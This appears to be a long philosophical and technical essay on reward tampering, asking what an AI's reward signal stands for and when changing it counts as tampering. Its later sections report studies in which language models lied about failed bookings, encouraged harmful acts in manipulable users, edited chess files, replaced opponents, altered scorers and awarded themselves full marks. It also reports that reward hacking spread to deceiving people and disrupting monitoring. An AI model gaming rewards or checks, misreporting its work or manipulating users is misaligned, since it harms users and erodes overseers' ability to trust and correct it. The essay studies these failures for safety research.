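Ruth Millikan's version focuses on the signal's user. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was present, so the splash means danger, even in a false alarm. Similarly, a frog's visual signal guides its tongue, whose function is to obtain food. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither a retinal image nor reflected light feeds a frog. The signal therefore stands for food, which is distant.

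Critics object that the frog also needed oxygen and gravity, and that it gained nothing from an infected fly. Defenders answer the first objection by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since gravity is present whether or not the frog sees anything. Millikan answers the second by saying that the frog's visual system can't respond to infection, so its function can't be to produce signals that distinguish healthy flies from infected ones.

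Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), concentrated instead on the mechanism that produces the signal. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina. According to Garson's summary in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Neander takes the worm to be the signal's content because the retinal image carries information about the worm but not vice versa. The same reasoning traces the register's content back from the log to the reading to the air.

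The rule may make the register stand for something more distant than the atmosphere, though. Schulte imagines insects that turn red after eating potassium, and toads that need potassium and so evolve to catch red insects. Neander wanted perception to represent surface properties such as redness, but her rule implies that the toads' perception represents the potassium that causes the redness. Likewise, if every high reading in the weather AI's history followed a mass of cold air from the north, the rule might make the register stand for the cold air, or for whatever caused it to move south.

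### Three unlike sensors

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), and Schulte both give a central place to perceptual constancy. As a tennis ball flies towards someone, its image on their retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. The same perceptual state goes with many images, so the ball's actual size, rather than any particular image, is a good candidate for what the state represents.

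Engineers could build something similar for the weather AI. Suppose that the pressure rises from 1,000 to 1,030 hectopascals and that three instruments respond:

- The mercury in a tube climbs from 750 to 773 millimetres.
- The boiling point of water rises from 99.6 to 100.4 degrees Celsius.
- A satellite records that the oxygen in the air absorbs more sunlight, because there is 3% more air overhead.

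Heat, vibration and cloud each disturb only one of the three instruments, and the pressure is the only cause that all three instruments share. A program enters a state R when at least two of the instruments indicate high pressure. R can't stand for the height of the mercury, because it sometimes occurs when the mercury is low. For the same reason, it can't stand for the boiling point or the sunlight.

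A critic can still say that R stands for a list: mercury and boiling point, or mercury and sunlight, or boiling point and sunlight. Schulte rules this out by requiring the content to be the state's most natural normal cause, meaning the one that least resembles a list. If two causes are equally natural, such as redness and potassium, he chooses the more immediate one. Garson objects that the first requirement is ad hoc, and that the choice between redness and potassium has nothing to do with distance. Everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect, but they disagree about which of the insect's properties it represents.

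Garson prefers Dretske's answer, which relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to detect them by smell too. Any earlier list of proximal signs will then be out of date, but "rattlesnake" will still describe what the signal stands for. The weather program could similarly add a tide gauge, since the sea drops by about a centimetre for each extra hectopascal of pressure. With four instruments, six pairs can trigger R instead of three, but high pressure still causes the readings in every pair.

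This answer has a weakness that resembles Demski's rival hypothesis about bridges. The description "whatever signs the program has learned to use" also stays correct as the list grows, and it describes something proximal. Garson himself writes that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli it happens to recruit, so he seems to concede the point. The debate is still open, and Schulte defends his original proposal against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

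Now suppose the AI can influence all three instruments. It pumps air over the mercury, warms the thermometer in the boiling water and alters the satellite's data. Because the AI can choose to make all three wrong at once, the odds of random errors coinciding don't apply. If each instrument were independently wrong 1% of the time, at least two would be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time.

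Theories based on history still classify the result correctly. Pressure was the normal cause of R when the engineers built and tested the program, so R stands for pressure and is now false. But the argument that R stands for pressure depended on pressure being the only common cause, and the AI's plan is now one too. If the program keeps adding new signs, it may start using the AI's commands as a fourth instrument, because they agree with R so reliably. After enough of this, R's history would support the claim that R stands for the AI's plan as much as the claim that it stands for pressure.

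The content of R also doesn't give the AI a reason to keep R accurate. An AI could represent both that R means high pressure and that the pressure is low, and still produce R because its reward depends on R.

### What a reward stands for

The easiest explanation is that the number in the register stands for atmospheric pressure because its designers meant it to, just as the word "pressure" gets its meaning from the people who use it. This doesn't help philosophers who want to explain minds, because it assumes minds that can already mean something. Engineers can still use it, although the number's meaning then changes with the purpose, as it did for the operator of the pressurized test chamber. The designers' intention also doesn't have to match anything in the AI.

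Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how the system learned. He starts from Dretske's idea that behaviour becomes action when learning connects it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. He adds that learning must depend on what outputs lead to. An image classifier learns to match each picture with its correct label, and its answers have no effect on the next picture. A reinforcement learner may choose an action with no immediate reward because it makes a later reward possible. For Butlin, only the reinforcement learner has goals. A copy trained on examples to imitate it would lack goals even if it behaved identically. The reinforcement learner itself keeps its goals after its training ends.

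Butlin takes part of his argument from Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can create functions as natural selection does, because both preserve features for their effects. Persistence alone doesn't give a feature a function. If fumes from a leaking hose overcome everyone who tries to fix it, the leak lasts because of its effects, but leaking isn't the hose's function.

This history may give the weather AI a goal without settling whether that goal is distant. Suppose training strengthened the habit of cooling the air. Cooling raised the pressure, which raised the reading, which raised the reward, and the learner then made cooling more likely. The habit persisted because of all these effects. Butlin describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to cumulative reward, which suggests that the goal is the reward, the last effect in the chain before the learner.

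A false image of a fly doesn't nourish a frog, so selection acted through real flies. But a false number in the register strengthens the AI's habits exactly as a true one would. Millikan's argument therefore applies to the atmosphere only if some later step depends on it, for example if the designers check the weather and discard AIs that fail to change it. An AI that had already found the domes during training would also have a different history, in which local air pressure explained its success.

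Shea has also examined a signal inside the learning process. Many learners use the difference between what they expected and what they found:

$$\delta = \left[r + V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward, and V is the learner's estimate of future reward from the old state s or the new state s′. If a mouse expects no reward after a sound but then receives cheese worth 1, δ is 1, and the mouse comes to value the sound. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such signals are about other representations, namely the learner's own expectations. On this view, not every signal in a reward system has to stand for something distant.

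The remaining option is that a signal's present use determines what it stands for. The usual argument for this is Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. He has no history, so on a strictly historical theory his thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes that his thoughts have meaning because we can best explain them as optimized to match the world, much as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent.

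An engineer who wants to predict tampering has reason to judge what a signal stands for by its present use, since Butlin's reinforcement learner and its imitator would build the same domes. But as long as the AI does not tamper, present use is consistent with the signal standing for either the atmosphere or the readings. Examining the internal workings of some systems may help. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners which search ahead through a model of their environment can act for reasons in a reasonable sense. In such a system, one can at least ask which predicted quantity determines the choice of plan, though asking what that quantity stands for raises the distality problem again.

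### The function in the box

Demski explains tampering as a confusion between use and mention. "Rome has many churches" uses the name Rome, while "'Rome' has four letters" mentions it. In Demski's account, if designers put a utility function in a box, a reward-maximizing agent maximizes "the function in the box", whatever that function is, so replacing it with an easier one is a good plan. Dewey's observation-utility agent uses the function itself to judge its plans, including any plan to replace it. Similarly, a soldier who must obey "the orders on the notice board" can make his job easier by rewriting the notice, but rewriting it doesn't help a soldier whose job is to guard the bridge.

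He connects this with direction of fit, crediting the philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein. One should change a belief to match the world, but change the world to match a goal. In a thermostat, the thermometer reading should change to match the room, while the room should change to match the dial. Someone who warms the thermometer with a thumb until it agrees with the dial has treated a report as the thing to be changed, and the room stays cold.

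*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the same contrast with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its user the most pleasant delusions possible but makes the user useless to the real world. An agent that maximizes reward would enter the machine, while an agent that maximizes the utility of the world's state would not. Their values for an action a are

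$$V^{\text{RL}}(a)=\sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r, \qquad V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

where B gives the agent's probabilities for states s and rewards r. The reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so falsifying it adds nothing.

Demski also describes an agent that uses its function and still has the old problem. This agent is an AI that wants whatever an ideal society would choose after careful thought, but it can only estimate that choice. It works out that the imagined society would contain a copy of itself, which could take over the deliberations. By deciding to seize control, the AI could make its own goal easy to satisfy. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of the goal and count only their effects on the real world. He warns that his overall picture is probably too neat.

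### Reward as evidence

When designers can't write the function down, the agent has to learn it, and rewards are an obvious source of evidence. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, compares reward with perception. A retinal signal updates a person's estimate of how far away something is, but the estimate is about distance, not the retina. On his view, biological reward signals work the same way, updating an estimate of "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximize. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* similarly proposes that someone who tries escamoles (edible ant larvae) and enjoys them learns something about their own values.

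An artificially produced reward would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause the viewer knows. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward signal. He also shows that ordinary learning can find basic value if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically wrong, such as when it tracks sugar but basic value is healthy eating.

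Treating reward as evidence isn't enough by itself, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* had already shown. Suppose that an agent takes each reward at face value. If it sees reward r in state s, it rejects every utility function that doesn't give s a value of r. All the functions that remain agree about s, so

$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r$$

where C gives the agent's beliefs about the utility function u. The expected utility of every plan is then the same as its expected reward, and the agent tampers like any reward-maximizer.

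The paper's remedy compares two predictions of the agent's reward. If the agent fixes its register at 1, its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. If its beliefs about utility are evenly divided between 0 and 1 for that state, they give a reward of 1 a probability of only 0.5. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. It then has no incentive to falsify its reward. However, its designers must give it beliefs that make the predictions agree wherever the reward has not been falsified, and the paper leaves open how to do this reliably.

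De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that basic value matches anything outside the mind. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. So the weather AI could follow de Font-Reaulx's recommendation and treat its rewards as evidence of a hidden quantity, but his theory doesn't require that quantity to be atmospheric pressure.

### Fact or convention

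Each theory refers to objective facts, such as which events caused a signal or which habits a reward strengthened. The theories differ over which of these facts determine content, and philosophers test them mainly against judgements about familiar cases. Philosophers disagree even about these cases, variously saying that the toad's cells represent a worm, an edible snack or a small elongated object moving along its longest axis. A commenter on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that further progress requires strong and arguably unscientific assumptions about which properties can be part of a signal's content. Schulte's preference for natural causes is roughly this kind of assumption.

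A comment on Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts realist accounts, on which each representation has its own content, with instrumentalist ones, on which content belongs to a coherent pattern of behaviour. A realist could say that an AI that builds domes has a state that means atmospheric pressure, and that the AI acts against that state's content. An instrumentalist would probably say instead that the AI cares about the readings, since that makes the best sense of its behaviour.

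With one barometer, the choice of what the register stands for looks like a convention. Dretske said that an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to misrepresent it. Several different kinds of sensor and a record of how the system developed narrow the choice, because they rule out any single instrument as the thing represented, but they don't rule out every proximal description. The convention still has practical consequences. A team that says its register stands for the atmosphere is committed to repairing the barometer when its reading doesn't match the actual pressure, but would have nothing to repair if it said the register stood for the reading.

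## Cases in which the target is itself an opinion or a record

A team that wants high atmospheric pressure can check its register against the atmosphere. Suppose instead that a company builds a personal assistant to satisfy its user, and scores it by the user's rating of her satisfaction. If the assistant forges the rating, the score rises but her satisfaction doesn't, so this is ordinary tampering. But the assistant could also change what she wants so that she is satisfied with less. Her satisfaction and her rating would then both rise. The rating would be accurate and the assistant would have met its target, but the company would probably not consider this a success.

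### Preferences before any manipulation

Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. Her preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so her ratings go up. In their corrupted-feedback model, they restore a boundary by defining the true reward as her satisfaction according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". Any difference between those preferences and the ones she reports counts as corruption. If she gives the assistant five stars for an evening of games, and her earlier, idealized self would have given it two, the corruption is three stars.

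This works only if someone can already recognise manipulation. A user who takes up chess after the assistant explains the rules has also acquired a new preference, but her rating of the next game is corrupt only if the explanation was manipulative. The REALab simulator avoids this difficulty because the experimenters specify the true reward themselves, and a moved block can represent either a corrupted preference or a corrupted report.

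### Discovering a goal and choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse which learning processes an agent could manipulate by asking whether its actions can affect the goal it learns. In their model, each complete history h of actions and observations gives the agent probabilities for the possible reward functions R. The learning process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come entirely from the agent's beliefs about which environment μ it is in:

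$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it ends up with on average.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and permanently adopts the answer. The child will earn 10 by aiming to be a banker and 1 by aiming to be a doctor.

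| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, with even odds of either | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each with even odds | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the bottom row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the answer when the parents disagree, even though both parents offer the same odds. So the child isn't discovering a fact about the right career.

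A chess example shows that an agent can have reason to interfere with how its reward is set even when doing so leaves the odds unchanged. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward if the other colour wins instead. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

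Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1, money lies one step north and a stethoscope lies one step south. If both parents are certain to say "doctor", the agent gets the highest reward by its own calculation if it never asks them. Without an answer, it gives each career half the weight, so it takes the money and calculates its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its reward would be −0.1 under the answer it avoided. An assistant could similarly avoid asking its user a question because the answer is likely to be inconvenient.

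The proposed remedy relies on a counterfactual. If designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximize the reward someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. In the grid, an agent that took its goal from what the mother would say on a fixed default route went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

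For an assistant, the corresponding target is what the user would have wanted without the assistant. That is reasonably definite for her taste in food but much less so for a question she would never have considered alone, where the equation has no fact about the environment to work with. The remedy also ignores good changes of mind, as does Hibbard's proposal to judge outcomes by people's earlier views. Armstrong and colleagues accept a related drawback. They say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

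### Which version of the person to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an agent that can change the reward function of the person it serves. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates doing nothing at 10 per step and the conspiracy theories at −100. After one exposure, he believes them and rates them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original ratings.

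Over five steps, doing nothing gives 5 × 10 = 50. Constant exposure gives more if Bob's view at each moment counts (−100 + 4 × 100 = 300), but less if only his original view counts (−500).

In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to, but he would hate the life once he became a poet.

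| Objective | Whose rating counts | Does the AI convert Bob? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | Yes, over three or more steps | Pays for changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Yes, even over one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | No | Would keep Bob a believer if he started as one, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
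| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the AI | No | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each moment, but the AI may not alter how he develops | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob now, looking one step ahead | No | Allows clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
| Privileged | One version that the designers select | Depends on the version | Designers have to select it |
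| ParetoUD | Every version must do at least as well as under inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues find no objective that avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. They note that maximizing a recommender system's clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, because each click expresses the user's view at that moment. Standard training of language models on human ratings, they add, resembles the final objective, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

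The examples show that "satisfy the user" doesn't specify a target when the AI can change the user. They can't be used to estimate how often real systems would behave like the ones described, because the examples are built to expose weaknesses and these correspondences are approximate.

### Models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested an early version of the problem with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The experiment covered four kinds of use and 128,000 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour appeared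 within a few rounds.

Three of the four settings relate the rating to the target in different ways:

- In the booking setting, the user wanted a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim success. The rating came from a false belief about the ticket, so the measurement had failed.
- In the therapy setting, the user wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to give it. The rating accurately reported the user's approval, and the fault lay in using approval as a proxy for the user's welfare.
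- In the advice setting, the user was undecided about a harmful act. The model learned to leave out the risks, the user went ahead and enjoyed it, and the later ratings improved. Here the model had helped to create the opinion that scored it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no worse than before training.

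Attempts to fix the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Similar harms emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

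All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. A milder version of the problem has since appeared with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this and other changes probably contributed. The company released the update because users in a small trial had liked it, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

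*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, similarly found that models which predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, for example, so the predictor learns to favour thanks and good wishes. The developers kept these predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

Feedback may amplify sycophancy without being its only source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models before preference training, although that finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

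*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, reports the result that is hardest to classify. Users gave thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. According to the study, this could reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences or a lasting human desire to defer to others. If people do want to defer, the ratings measure their wishes correctly, and anyone who objects must appeal to something other than those wishes.

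### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues give a strong reason to think that nobody can separate manipulation from teaching without a further ethical standard. They replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired but at 100 once energized. The states, actions and numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the formal structure must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the AI to convert Bob.

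One answer is that the model leaves out facts that would distinguish the two ways of persuading someone, and that these facts needn't be ethical. One such fact may be whether the same method would have worked if the claim had been false. For example, an assistant might try to persuade someone that old yeast is ruining her bread. If it has her bake one loaf with old yeast and one with new, she will be convinced only if the yeast matters. If it flatters her for being clever enough to suspect the yeast, she may be convinced either way. An experimenter could measure the difference by having the assistant argue for false claims too.

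This test works for some apparent counterexamples. A child may accept a spelling only because the teacher says so, but a competent teacher would have said something else if the spelling were different. The test works less well for omissions. The advice model could mislead the user without saying anything false, by leaving out the risks. Since nobody can mention every fact, someone has to decide which facts the user should have been told.

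The test is also little help with Diana, because a desire to go running isn't true or false. ParetoUD is meant to avoid the ethical question by allowing only influence that no version of her would rate below inaction. But this gives tired Diana a veto, which is itself an ethical choice, and the trainer ends up doing nothing. People could instead say in advance which changes they would welcome, but later requests may conflict with what they said. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The assistant still has to decide which version of Alice has authority.

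So when the assistant changes a user's beliefs, a factual test can largely distinguish teaching from manipulation. When the assistant changes the user's tastes or ambitions, the designers need a standard for which changes are acceptable, and they can't get that standard from the user's ratings.

### When a record makes the fact

Records can have the same problem without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a bank owes a customer 300, and a program changes her recorded balance from 300 to 1,300. If the program broke into the bank's computer, the new entry is false, because the bank still owes her 300. But the bank's own lending program could make the same physical edit when it grants her a loan of 1,000. The entry would then be true, because making it is how the bank comes to owe her the extra money.

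The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), explains such facts by rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A printed note counts as money because people collectively accept a rule that gives it that status. In the bank example, the context is the bank's lending procedure. A new number counts as a credit when that procedure produces it, and an intruder's number doesn't meet that condition.

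Searle originally described magnetic traces on a bank's computer disks as a form of money. The philosopher Barry Smith objected that the traces only represent money, and Searle conceded the point in their published exchange of 2003. Under Searle's original view, an intruder who rewrote the traces would have created money. If the traces instead represent what the bank owes, they can be wrong, and an intruder can falsify them.

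A chess position stored in a file works much the same way. When two programs play without a physical board, the file may be the only place where the position exists. But the rules define the position as the result of legal moves from the starting array, so a program that deletes its opponent's queen from the file has falsified the record of the game, and a list of the moves would expose the change. Some language models have made edits of this kind in experiments. If a chess teacher opens the same file to set an exercise, however, whatever position she saves is correct.

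Some records are authoritative even when they are mistaken. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a scorer whose rulings are final even when they are wrong under the scoring rule. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. Bribing the scorer corrupts the measurement in an ordinary game but can't make the score inaccurate in scorer's discretion, even if it breaks some other rule.

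The same distinction applies to the assistant. A company can treat a user's rating as final and still accept that the rating is wrong if the user believes in a ticket that doesn't exist. If the company instead defines good service as whatever earns a high rating, it is playing scorer's discretion. The score-only contest in *Defining AI wireheading* is the same kind of game.

Searle's critics disagree about how much such rules depend on what people think. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that one can restate "counts as" rules as rules about how to behave, which last because people have reason to keep following them. On their account, the intruder's entry is false because the bank would reverse it and the customer would have no claim to the money. If an AI persuaded everyone to honour such entries permanently, it would have changed the institution, and later entries of that kind would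 be true. We would again have to ask whether it persuaded them fairly, and we would face the same difficulties as with Bob and Diana.

This doesn't apply to every social fact. Amie Thomasson points out that some, such as recessions, can exist without anyone having a concept of them. If an AI edits the unemployment figures or convinces the public that business is good, that doesn't itself give anyone a job. Public confidence may affect the economy later, but the edited figures are false when the AI publishes them.

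### Targets without a boundary

Tampering is possible only if the measurement can differ from the target. The bank balance can be tampered with because the bank can owe 300 while its computer holds 1,300. Tampering is impossible with the score in scorer's discretion, since no score could be wrong. If the target is "whatever the user approves of when she gives her rating", changing her opinion also changes the target, so it isn't tampering, but forging her rating would be.

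These cases therefore show that some targets lack a boundary, and that designers can choose such a target without noticing, but they don't refute the boundary in general. Preferences that a user hasn't yet formed are a harder case, because there may be no earlier opinion for her new one to misrepresent. If the designers want a boundary there, they have to supply a standard.

When an institution sets the standard, the boundary depends on people collectively, but not on any individual observer. A bank's customers and staff could adopt different rules, but an auditor can't make the intruder's entry true by describing the computer differently. The auditor can find the error by adding up the deposits and withdrawals, unless the intruder altered those records too.

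## How language models and their evaluators draw the line

Many language models now write and run programs on computers that also hold the tests and the scoring software, so evaluators have to decide which ways of getting a high score count as doing the task. They often have less to guide them than an auditor who suspects a false bank balance, who has a written rule and a list of deposits to check the balance against.

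### Altered scorers and replaced opponents

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that leading models were cheating on its tasks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lists this among cases in which models changed evaluation software while it was running. Changing the software is tampering, because the score no longer reflects how well the model did the task.

In an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), models played against a chess engine. Some edited the stored position, which can be both the state of the game and the record of it, and some replaced the engine with a dummy program. Replacing the engine is harder to classify, because the win may be the correct result of a real game, but the designers wanted a win against a different opponent.

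*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess test, one of METR's tasks and two tests about shutdown for five models. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after an instruction not to, and the wording of the prompt affected the results. METR had also varied the wording. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces its figures:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
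|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests METR made few attempts with each prompt, so the rise to 95% may be due to chance. But even an explicit reference to the designer's intention didn't stop the cheating.

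Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Denison and colleagues that language models trained in environments they could game may go on to tamper with their own reward. In November 2025, Anthropic's research examined reward hacking in the kind of training used for commercial models. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

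Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it can perform the same hack without disobeying anyone. If this reduces later deception, what the model learns from a hack depends partly on whether the designers permitted it, much as Armstrong's verdict on the tricked inspector depends on what the laboratory wanted. But researchers have only a limited understanding of why the method works, and later experiments have found limitations.

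### Two scores for the same run

In a simulated world, evaluators can calculate both the reward an agent receives and the reward they intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) did this with small puzzles on a grid. It concedes that some puzzles may be unfair to the agent, because the agent can't observe the performance function used to judge it.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the puzzles to four language models. The prompts showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but did not state a goal or explain the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

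In the Tomato Watering puzzle, the agent can water plants or use a bucket that makes every plant appear watered. The hidden reward counts the plants that are really watered:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps show that the measurement failed, but not that the models understood this. Nobody had told them that the plants mattered rather than their appearance. The models' observed rewards were also far below the maximum, so they probably did not use the bucket systematically.

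The researchers tested a similar objection in another puzzle, Boat Race, in which arrow tiles give a reward for moving around a track. An agent can game this reward by stepping on and off one tile instead of completing laps. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction. Leaving out the goal therefore explains part of the failure, but stating it did not bring the weaker model up to the stronger one's level.

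The designers' hidden score can also mislead. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, near the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. The score correctly recorded that the agent had not resisted, but it was not the evidence of a safer disposition that the designers wanted.

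Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both rewards, with no such gap between them. After training in Boat Race, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. They found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a complete lap, so training had no example of the better behaviour to reinforce.

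### Agents that supply their own signal

When a language model grades its own work, part of the measurement channel is the model's own output. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model gave itself a grade between 0 and 1 after each answer, and that grade was its reward. In a second, it still graded itself, but an external score set the reward. A control group received the external score and gave no grades.

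If honest work earns an average of at most r, which is less than 1, then a model that can always award itself 1 gains at least 1 − r by doing so:

$$Q^*(s,a_{\text{grade}}) - Q^*(s,a_{\text{task}}) \ge 1-r$$

Here Q* is the best total reward the model can expect after an action. In the summarization task, Llama's control version scored about 0.20, so awarding itself full marks would gain it about 0.80. As the formula predicts, the self-graded version's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed low, at about 0.05.

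When the grade had no effect on the reward, the average grade for summaries still exceeded the external score by about 0.55. Africa and Ting call this overconfidence, but some of the gap may come from the external score, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score for using different words. The comparison between the conditions is stronger evidence, because ROUGE has the same weakness in each.

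Africa and Ting classify the inflated grades as wireheading, not as exploitation of a badly chosen reward, because the model manipulates the measurement process. An engineer could object that this system was built to accept any grade the model gave, so inflating the grades would be gaming. But if the intended conditions include an honest grade, the inflation is tampering. The same question about what "as built" covers arose with the robot that closed its eyes.

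Metoyer studied a different self-supplied signal, using reinforcement learners that were not language models. In a small grid game, an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also has three internal needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, which start at 0.5 and grow over time. Relieving them earns a reward:

$$r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{3} h_k^2$$

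D is the total drive, so these rewards can't add up to more than its starting value, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer then added an action that resets every need to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 training runs, while agents without it did so in 71 of 80.

In the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn a total reward of at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and finishing the game. The trained agents abandoned the game and earned about 0.7, so they failed to learn a strategy that their own reward favoured. In one set-up, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success in all 20 runs.

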